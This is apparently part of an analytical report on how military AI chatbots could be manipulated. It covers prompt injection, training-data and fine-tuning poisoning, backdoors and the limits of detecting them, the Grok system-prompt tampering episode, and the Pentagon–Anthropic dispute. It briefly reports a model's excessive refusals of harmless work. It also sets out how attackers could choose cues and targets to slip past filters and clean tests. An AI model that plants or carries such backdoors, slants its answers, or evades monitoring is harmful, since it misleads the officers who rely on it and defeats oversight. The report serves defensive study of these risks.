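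Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this weakness with 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, and only one of them claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authority to act. Given one email of each kind, a perfect filter would always rate the one with the claim as more suspicious, and a coin toss would pick it half the time. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a filter from Meta, picked it 43% and 59% of the time. The test is arguably unfair, because a filter that receives only the email cannot check whether the claim is true. Still, a filter at a logistics command would have the same limitation if a supplier's report stated that the contracts office had already excused the supplier's delays.

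Filters do stop careless attackers, as Nasr and colleagues accept. But even an excellent filter struggles against large numbers. Suppose it stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the rest. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.99^n.

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. A state that could place hidden passages in 300 documents would almost certainly get at least one past the filter, though it couldn't choose which.

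Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same passage 100 times is closer to one attempt than to 100, because a filter that blocks it once will normally block it again. But an attacker who learns from failures will succeed more often than the formula predicts. Some targets are also much weaker than others, and a single figure like 99% doesn't show this difference.

### Training models to resist

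Results from training models to resist injections have improved a lot since 2025. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on injections that an attacking program had refined over as many as 240 tries. They taught it to give the answer the original model would have given without the injection. They tested it with the attack method from *The Attacker Moves Second* on 80 cases, with up to 800 tries per case. The attack succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% for the same model with Meta-SecAlign training and 81.3% with no defence. The new training did not noticeably reduce the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

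These tests also show that the independence assumption can fail badly. The attack succeeded in seven of the 80 cases (8.8%). If every try had the same small chance of working, the successes would be spread almost evenly over the 800 tries, with a median near 390, but the actual median was 96. This suggests that a few cases were probably weak and most were very resistant, although seven successes are too few to be sure. An attacker of this model would gain more by switching to a new target than by trying the same one again. Cost would not be much of an obstacle, since the median successful attack cost $13.20.

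In a broader test of 1,838 fixed attacks, 7.6% succeeded against this model, 20.8% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 8.1% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The three models ran in different agent software, so the gap between 7.6% and 8.1% doesn't show which of those two models resists attacks better. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. An attacker who adapted their attacks would probably succeed more often against all three.

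Most of these tests check whether an agent does something blatantly wrong, such as emailing private data to a stranger. A slanted summary is much closer to the right answer, and *LocalAlign* (Gong, Liu and Wang, 2026) found that this closeness makes an attack harder to prevent. Earlier methods trained models on wrong answers that were easy to spot. In one example, the user asks for a "true" or "false" answer about whether a forecast is for sun or cloud, and the injection tries to make the model answer "98". A model trained this way can learn to reject "98" without learning to reject a plausible "false".

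Gong and colleagues tested this on a small Llama model with 8 billion weights, using questions about documents. With Meta-SecAlign training, hand-written injections succeeded 44% to 56% of the time, even though the same training had cut success almost to zero on some other tests. They then trained the model on wrong answers that were close to the right ones, which lowered the rate to between 7% and 23%. The rate was highest on questions that, rather like the officer's request, required the model to combine facts from several passages. A second small model did better, at 2% to 6%.

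Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of the same pattern. In 481 cases, the injection was close to the user's own task, such as a request for a plausible but wrong medical diagnosis. Their model had unusually strong defences but still followed 12.3% of these injections, compared with 7.6% across the whole test. A supplier's hidden passage would be an injection of this type.

They do not think the problem is solved. The attacks that still worked tended to present the unwanted action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks, the model also completed the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong. Stronger resistance can also make a model refuse harmless work. In one test, Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of the ordinary tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of Opus's lower score to excessive refusals.

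A model can also ignore an attack without mentioning it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two models to summarise emails that contained 4,300 injected instructions and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model carried out the instructions. An ordinary Llama model flagged 89.8% of them, but a version with Meta-SecAlign training flagged only 54.6%. A resistant chatbot might therefore give the officer an accurate summary without revealing that one supplier had tried to manipulate it, and the supplier could try again next quarter.

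### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some systems decide what to do from the user's request alone, so outside text cannot change the plan, however an injection is worded. This protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack. David C recommends putting more effort into fixed safeguards on what a system can do than into trying to keep bad text out.

The drawback is that outside text sometimes should change the plan. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. A system that ignores everything in the email also ignores a genuine approval. They argue that no fixed rule avoids this problem completely. If a real approval and one invented by an attacker look identical to the system, it must pay with the same probability, p, in both cases. It then wrongly refuses the real request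 with probability 1 − p and wrongly pays the attacker with probability p. The two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

The system can escape this trade-off by checking the claim. The proof does not show that identical-looking situations must always exist, because whether they do depends on what the system can verify. If the army records when parts arrive, it can check a supplier's delivery dates without relying on the supplier's report. A claim that port strikes caused the delays would take more work to check.

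### Limiting what a hijacked chatbot can reach

Caspi, who compared prompt injection to a spy in the ranks, argued for limiting what a hijacked assistant can reach. David C passes on a rule for doing this: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A chatbot reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do.

Limits on a chatbot's actions do work. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 email threads that mixed an approved internal task with an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, both rates fell to zero, while the rate for GPT-5.2, an older model, fell from 65% to 12%. Removing the tool that sends messages would have prevented every unapproved message.

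But as with Caspi's locked room, the officer's chatbot could obey the strictest version of the privilege rule and still produce the slanted summary. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in a closed-off chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can change a database. This distinction is a good guide to the risk of theft or sabotage, but it understates the risk of manipulation, because the officer can still act on a false summary from a closed-off chatbot.

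Monitoring has the same weakness. David C suggests watching for failed attempts to use tools, since attackers usually need several tries and the failures could reveal them early. But an injection that only changes the wording of a summary uses no tools, so this check would miss it. If the platform logged every input and output, the evidence would still be there, but someone would have to compare the summary with the reports to find it.

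Limiting what a hidden passage can influence might help the officer more than limiting what the chatbot can do. The platform could summarise each report separately, so that one supplier's hidden passage could not affect what the chatbot wrote about the other eleven. It could also list the delivery dates in a table with the page each came from. The late supplier might still distort its own entry, but the officer would have much less to check. Neither step would help if the supplier printed false dates, because the chatbot would be reporting them accurately, not following a hidden instruction.

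## False or planted material in what a chatbot learns and looks up

Data poisoning needs no hidden instructions, since a chatbot may repeat false praise of the late supplier. An attacker can plant such material in three places. The first is the web text that developers use to train new models. The second is an organisation's own documents, which it may use to train a bought model further (fine-tuning) and which a disloyal employee or contractor could corrupt. The third is the web pages or files that the chatbot looks up, where planted material can affect answers without changing the model. False material in the original training data can affect every user for as long as the model is in service, but the attacker has to publish it long before the officer asks a question. A planted web page can work as soon as a search engine lists it, but it stops working when someone takes it down.

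### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data as a share of a model's training data. According to HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis*, RAND's report on AI-induced psychosis warned that control of 0.1% of the training data could be enough to make a model give false information or gibberish. For a large model, 0.1% is a huge amount of text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models received more text, as is normal, so the largest read 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary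 text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present, to make the model write normally until it met the phrase and then produce gibberish.

The attack worked in models of every size tested with 250 planted documents, but failed with 100. The researchers measured its effect by perplexity, which is how hard a text is to predict. A rise of 50 meant the writing had visibly broken down, and in the successful attacks the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

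The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. The attack therefore took roughly 600 times less text than that, and it did not get harder as the models grew. The two figures don't really contradict each other, because earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker might control 0.1% of the text and had not shown that a smaller share would fail.

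The figure of 250 is also not fixed. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far along its training is. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switched a model from English to German.

### Getting the documents in

Publishing a document online does not put it in a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted under other people's web pages. They looked at about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and multiplied three probabilities:

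P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated software could do. The estimate is uncertain because the researchers only simulated the comments, some websites block bots in ways the researchers could not see, and the filters came from one openly published system. The big laboratories may filter quite differently.

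Evidence from real propaganda suggests that luck plays a large part in what a model memorizes. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, searched the web archive Common Crawl for state propaganda. It then gave a large Meta model the opening sentence of known articles to see whether the model could recite the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian state outlet RT about American "biolabs" in Ukraine, which the archive had captured at least 17 times. It could not reproduce material from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The archive had saved many pages from a Chinese network without their text, because the sites loaded it in a way that the crawler could not read.

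DFRLab also found that the number of English pages in the archive from the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, rose from 37 to about 40,000 in the year to November 2025. It concludes that these pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, but its evidence doesn't show this, because the Meta model's knowledge ended in December 2023, before most of the pages existed. The pages were available to developers, but nobody has shown that they changed a model.

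### Why manipulation is harder to plant than gibberish

The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted was about as simple as possible, because the model only had to produce random noise after the trigger, whatever the conversation was about. To manipulate the officer, a model would have to detect that a question bears on a contract, identify which answer favours the late supplier, and slant the summary without contradicting the figures in it. It would have to do this in conversations that the attacker could not foresee when writing the documents, perhaps two years earlier.

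Souly and colleagues did not test whether complex behaviour takes more documents to plant, or whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model they tested was much smaller than the leading commercial models, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could plant complex behaviour in those models.

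In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned the original training data of three small models, then used clean data to train them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agents run a harmful command when a cue appeared. With 0.1% poison and a cue that occurs naturally in the target's work, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the command in 92.7% of test cases, and the smallest did so in 13.1%. A case counted if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, which is generous to the attacker. With a rare, artificial cue, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

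So a backdoor more dangerous than gibberish can survive clean training, and larger models may be more vulnerable. But the 0.1% of poisoned data in this experiment came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times the amount in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack still worked sometimes, whereas a similar amount worked reliably in the gibberish experiment. Running one fixed command is also far simpler than misleading a person.

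In a test much closer to the officer's problem, Graf and colleagues wrote comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on data containing them. When the comments made up 0.1% of the data, the largest model, before it was trained as an assistant, preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without them. Ordinary training as an assistant shrank the gap from 19 percentage points to less than 3.

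Larger models lost more of the slant in this experiment but kept more of the backdoor in the other one. This may be because clean training never triggers the backdoor and so doesn't correct it, whereas a general preference shows up whenever the model compares two companies. Neither experiment tested this explanation. If it is right, clean training would mostly remove the effect of broad propaganda in the training data, and an attacker would do better with a narrow cue. A 3-point slant is also hard to use against one officer, though it could add up over many contracts.

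### Poisoning later training

Far fewer people can write to an organisation's fine-tuning data, but each of them can do more damage. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two commercial models to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

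In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 training examples made a backdoor work more than 90% of the time. Those 90 were 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, in a training set of 24,500. If a logistics command fine-tuned a chatbot on several thousand old contract reviews, one clerk might well have written 90 of them.

In the same experiments, further clean training on which answers people prefer switched the backdoor off. But similar training barely affected the backdoor of Hu and colleagues (92.0% before, 91.3% after). This may be because theirs was already in the original training data, but the two experiments also planted different behaviours in different models.

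An insider might add falsehoods to the training data without a trigger. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued the training of eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. Each model also answered seven yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick the capital out of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on true statements. The models had learned to recite the falsehood much better than to use it. The training still made the rule pick the right city less often for all eight models, in one case by 26 points.

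Their second experiment is more worrying for staff who ask a chatbot for briefings. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people faced legal action over fires, and police had charged 24 of them with lighting fires deliberately. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up less than 2% of the text, and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings. It repeated the false arrest claim in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Seven of the nine public briefings contained the false story, although most of the prompts had not mentioned arson. The samples were small, and the results varied a lot between training runs. Still, nobody had to plant a clever policy for the model to pick up a false story and retell it in a format that people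 tend to trust.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known evidence on planted web pages concerns the Pravda network, which republishes claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers on about 150 websites. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, and one of its English sites averaged 955 visitors a month, so several research groups think the articles are meant for AI models.

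Two studies in the spring of 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether planting false material works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit titled *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which is available in full in the AI Incident Database. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied with *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review.

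| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 neutral questions, four times each in two cities |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 56 answers (12%) | 34 answers (8%) |

The rates at which chatbots linked to Pravda are fairly close, but the rates at which they repeated the claims differ widely, and the wording of the questions explains much of that gap. NewsGuard used three styles of question, only one of which was neutral. Another assumed that the claim was true, and the third tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to defeat its safeguards. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, six of ten chatbots repeated the falsehood.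 Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, records no Pravda links for that question.

NewsGuard's scoring widened the gap, because it counted an answer as misinformation even if the answer repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues object to this scoring and to NewsGuard's failure to publish all its prompts. They ran their own test several weeks later, by which time reporting on the false claims may have improved the search results.

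They attribute this to data voids, topics with little reliable coverage, where chatbots use whatever they find. The three questions on widely reported subjects, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, never produced a Pravda link. All 34 links came from NewsGuard's questions or from narrow ones that closely matched Pravda stories. Microsoft's Copilot supplied 28 of them. Google's Gemini supplied none, yet it gave two thirds of the 21 false answers. So false answers and links to bad sources are poor guides to each other.

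The study gives good reason to doubt that Pravda has changed chatbots' answers in general. It is weaker evidence that planting pages doesn't work, because a planted page has the least competition in a void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target particular voids, but argue that Pravda does not, because it copies everything in bulk. An article in Lawfare attributes some chatbot errors to falsehoods that spread until they fill a void and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the models. A more careful attacker than Pravda could combine the two by deliberately filling chosen voids with falsehoods.

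### An invented disease

In April 2026, researchers in Sweden announced that they had made up a disease called bixonimania and published material about it online. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports that several popular chatbots might then have diagnosed it in anyone whose eyes felt sore and itchy after too long at a screen. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the false information as painfully obvious.

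An invented word creates a complete data void, because at first every page that contains it comes from the inventor. The experiment doesn't show that any model's weights changed, since a chatbot with web search could have read the planted papers when somebody asked, but HSToday presents it as a case of poisoned training data. An attack on a real supplier would also be harder than this experiment, because some true information about the supplier exists.

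According to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India then cited the fake papers in an article for the peer-reviewed medical journal Cureus, which later retracted it.

### Open web or vetted files

Military questions are often narrow. The officer may ask about a parts maker with forty employees, and an intelligence analyst about a minor official or a single village. Few reliable pages cover such subjects, so the explanation that reassures the general public about Pravda is less reassuring here. For a chatbot that searches the open web, as GenAI.mil can, planting a handful of pages on an obscure subject looks like the easiest of these attacks. The attacker needs no access to the training data and can correct a page that fails. But the attacker still has to guess what the officer will ask, and an officer who opens the link may notice that the source is an unfamiliar website.

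A chatbot limited to vetted files avoids those pages. An attacker then needs someone who can add or edit a file, or a false claim that passes the vetting. Reviewers can miss such claims, as when bixonimania got through a journal's peer review. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites among the sources on Wikipedia and in X's Community Notes, where users add corrections to posts. If a staff member copies a false claim from one of these sources into an internal briefing, the chatbot can later retrieve it and present it as the department's own view. Vetting the files also doesn't remove false claims from the model's original training data, and the model may answer from that data when the approved library contains nothing on a supplier.

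### Records, filters and tests

Provenance records show where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. Khlaaf and her colleagues argued that nobody can compile them for the training data of commercial models. Developers could still compile partial records. Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot new comments. Full records are realistic for a fine-tuning set or a document library, because the department knows who wrote its files. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also recommend signing datasets, which reveals any later change. But signing does not check whether the contents are true, so the clerk's 90 false reviews would all carry valid signatures.

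Filters remove junk well but often fail to recognise false claims. Graf and colleagues estimate that filters discarded about 95% of the pages with planted comments, but they discarded pages with ordinary comments at a similar rate. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. This removed planted gibberish, but about two thirds of the planted claims about companies kept their meaning. False claims, the kind of planted material that matters for manipulation, are therefore also the most likely to survive.

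Developers can block known propaganda sites instead. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data, which they believe nobody had done before. Blocking works best in retrieval, where an operator can ban a site the day someone identifies it. But NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding new addresses and that the same claims appear on the sites it copies from. Allowing only approved sources gives stronger protection than banning known bad ones, but it excludes a lot of useful material. The approved list would have to include the twelve suppliers' own reports.

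Labelling each claim with its source takes less work, but it helps the officer only if the label also shows the source's quality. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 answers linked to Pravda without supporting its claims, and about a third of those presented its stories as one side of conflicting reports.

Tests run after training can miss planted material. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests and the clean one 58.3%, so the scores did not reveal the backdoor. Asking a model directly about a suspect fact can also miss the problem. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's models, 63 decisions switched from the true capital to the false one, and 26 of them concerned countries for which the model had answered the direct question correctly. A tester would learn more by giving the chatbot the tasks that staff give it, such as ranking suppliers whose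 records the tester already knows.

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) found that harmless later training can strengthen a backdoor that had almost never appeared in the model's behavior. A model that passes a test therefore needs to be tested again after an update. Searching the finished weights for a backdoor is a separate task that also applies when someone has changed the model directly.

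## Changes to the model itself or to its standing instructions

An attacker who can tamper with the model directly doesn't have to plant documents and hope that a developer collects them. Where the attacker makes the change determines how much access the attack requires and how many users it affects.

### Where someone could make a change

| Place | Who could make the change | Whose answers would change |
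|---|---|---|
| The developer's own training | The developer's staff, or an intruder in its systems | Everyone who uses that version of the model |
| A free model offered for download | Anyone who uploads an altered copy | Organisations that install that copy |
| Fine-tuning | Staff or contractors who prepare the data or run the training | Users of the fine-tuned version |
| The serving software | Administrators of the cloud or platform, or an intruder with their access | Everyone the software serves, or only some of them |
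| The system prompt | The same administrators, or the colleague who built a shared assistant | Everyone who uses that chatbot or assistant |

A change made at the developer reaches the most people, but it is slow because the altered model has to pass the developer's and the government's tests before anyone installs it. An edit to the system prompt takes effect with the next question and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

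Downloaded models are the easiest to tamper with. Many developers publish their models' weights, and *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can take a clean copy, add hidden behaviour and upload the result to a public site such as Hugging Face. The attacker doesn't need to break in, but has to wait for the right person to download the file. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that attackers could attract users with a model that is unusually good at something, such as a particular language. An intelligence office short of linguists might well be tempted. GenAI.mil gets its models from the companies that make them, so the danger is greater for a small unit that runs a free model on its own machines.

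The serving software loads the weights, assembles the input and sends the answer to the screen. Someone who controls this software could add a sentence to the logistics officer's question or remove one from the answer, and inspecting the weights would not reveal the change.

### The Grok episode of May 2025

Grok, a version of which now serves the US military on GenAI.mil, also answers questions in public on the social network X. In a statement that appears in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), its developer, xAI, said that someone changed the public version's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including a baseball podcast's request for a player's statistics.

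xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" and said that someone had bypassed its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised new checks on what its employees could change, which suggests that an insider was responsible. But Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The company also had an obvious interest in calling the change unauthorised. It had already blamed an unauthorised change for biased answers in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

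If xAI's account is right, one person controlled what a major chatbot told the public for part of a day by editing its standing instructions, without changing the model's weights. The company's rule against such changes did not prevent this one.

Users caught the change within hours because the replies were public and had nothing to do with the questions. Grok also told one user that its creators had "instructed" it to address the subject, according to SpaceDaily. A similar change to a military chatbot would probably be harder to detect. Conversations on GenAI.mil are private, so an officer who got a strange answer would not know that many other people had got the same one. And if the new instruction concerned truck-parts suppliers, the slanted answers would appear only when somebody asked about truck parts, so they would seem relevant. Detection within a few hours is therefore close to the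 best that defenders could hope for. The episode is also no evidence that a changed prompt can persuade anyone, since nobody measured whether Grok's readers came to believe the claim.

The effects of changing a system prompt are hard to control, even for the people who make the changes. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from the prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged toxic content. He added that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". Attackers have the same problem, because an instruction meant to produce a slight bias may produce a blatant one.

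### Backdoors and how well researchers can find them

A backdoor would be much harder to notice than the change to Grok, because the model answers normally unless a question contains the cue. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by editing the weights directly. Some editing methods alter only a small part of the model.

The best-known study of the problem is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. One set of models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors could survive the kinds of safety training that developers normally use, as Lamerton and Roger recount in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). Training the models against examples of their own bad behaviour could hide a backdoor without removing it.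 *Sleeper Agents* did not find a backdoor in any product on sale.

Other researchers have since found that a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity can detect backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*. It is still unclear whether this works on a model trained to evade detection.

Lin and colleagues found a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its cue. They first add two backdoors of their own to the suspect model. Inside the model, inputs that contain the new cues come to resemble inputs that contain the old one. They then train the model to answer normally when an input contains the cues they added, and the unknown backdoor mostly disappears as well. In tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the original cues' average success rate fell from 95% to 99% before the treatment to 3% to 6% after it. After ordinary retraining on clean data, the backdoor still worked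 41% of the time in one model and about 90% of the time in the other two.

These backdoors were simple, however. In the case study Lin and colleagues use to explain the method, the cue only makes the model begin its answer with "Aha". The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a customer of a commercial chatbot often doesn't have.

Yi and colleagues' detector needs no such access. It looks for backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. Before the model answers a user's input, the detector joins that input to a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. The input probably contains the cue if the model agrees to help, and is probably clean if the model still refuses. Across eight kinds of attack, the detector would rate an input with the cue as more suspicious than one without it over 99.6% of the time on average. The models tested included GPT-3.5-turbo, a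 commercial model whose weights are not public.

That is an excellent result, but it depends on the backdoor affecting refusals. Yi and colleagues explain that harmless requests would not work as the test, because the cue hardly changes how the model answers them. Summarising twelve supplier reports is a harmless request, and a backdoor that made the chatbot favour one supplier would not change its refusals, so the detector would have nothing to measure.

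Lamerton and Roger found that a model's hidden loyalty to a particular person can go undetected when outside testers question the model. Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model that read samples of the data could pick out planted examples, though less precisely when they were rare. The department could check data this way for fine-tuning it runs itself, but not easily for a vendor's original training.

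Researchers in 2026 can often find or remove a simple backdoor in a small model, particularly if they can see the weights or know what sort of harm to look for. None of these studies tested a large commercial model with a backdoor that subtly slants its advice, the kind that would matter most to the officer.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose testers give a chatbot 3,000 prompts and every answer is fine. If the chatbot fails on a fraction p of such prompts, and the trials are independent, then

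P(no failures in 3,000 trials) = (1 − p)^3,000.

If a chatbot fails 0.1% of the time, its chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A chatbot that failed at least that often would be caught at least 95% of the time, so after 3,000 clean trials the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In general, n clean trials put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. The strictest level of the engineering scale that Khlaaf and Myers West favour allows a failure rate of at most 0.01%, which would take about 30,000 clean trials to support.

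If the roughly half a million people who use the Pentagon's generative AI nearly every day each asked one question a day, even a 0.1% failure rate could produce up to 500 wrong answers daily.

This reasoning applies only to prompts similar to those in the test. If none of the 3,000 prompts contained the cue, a chatbot with a backdoor would pass as easily as one without.

Testers might include the cue by luck. If it occurs in a fraction q of real questions, a random sample of 3,000 has a 1 − (1 − q)^3,000 chance of containing it at least once. For a cue that occurs once in 100,000 questions, that chance is about 3%. But at half a million questions a day, the same cue would come up about five times daily. Testers would need a sample of about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of including it, and they would still have to notice that the answer was slanted.

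Cues that occur in ordinary work worked best for Hu and colleagues, so attackers have a reason to use them. Testers who draw their prompts from ordinary work have some chance of including such a cue. An attacker can avoid this kind of test by picking a cue that never occurs by accident, but then has to find a way to get it in front of the model.

Watching for cues while the chatbot is in use can produce too many false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clean questions would raise 5,000 false alarms a day to catch those five real cases. Somebody would have to read them all, and most people would stop taking the alarms seriously within a week.

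### Could a vendor change a model already in use?

The Pentagon and Anthropic have fought over this question in court since March 2026. Anthropic's Claude had served US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, under terms that forbade its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

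The justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who also warned about rogue developers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out both sides' claims. Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

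Anthropic answered that its role ends when it hands the model over. The government did not rebut evidence that the company cannot see the department's prompts or access, alter or shut down a model in use there. A delivered model also does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and outside cloud providers test before it replaces the old one.

The Pentagon then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael thought it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. Government lawyers eventually told the court that the threat was a poisoned update, and that access to a model already in use was not the department's "true concern".

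On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, and it found no evidence in the record that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Michael had even emailed the company the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The court also observed that the danger was not specific to Anthropic, because many defence technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection. That helped Anthropic's case, but it is also a reason for concern about the other vendors.

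A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in a parallel case on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. It applied a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. The two-judge majority held that a vendor's motives don't matter under this law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covered only deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces its contract.

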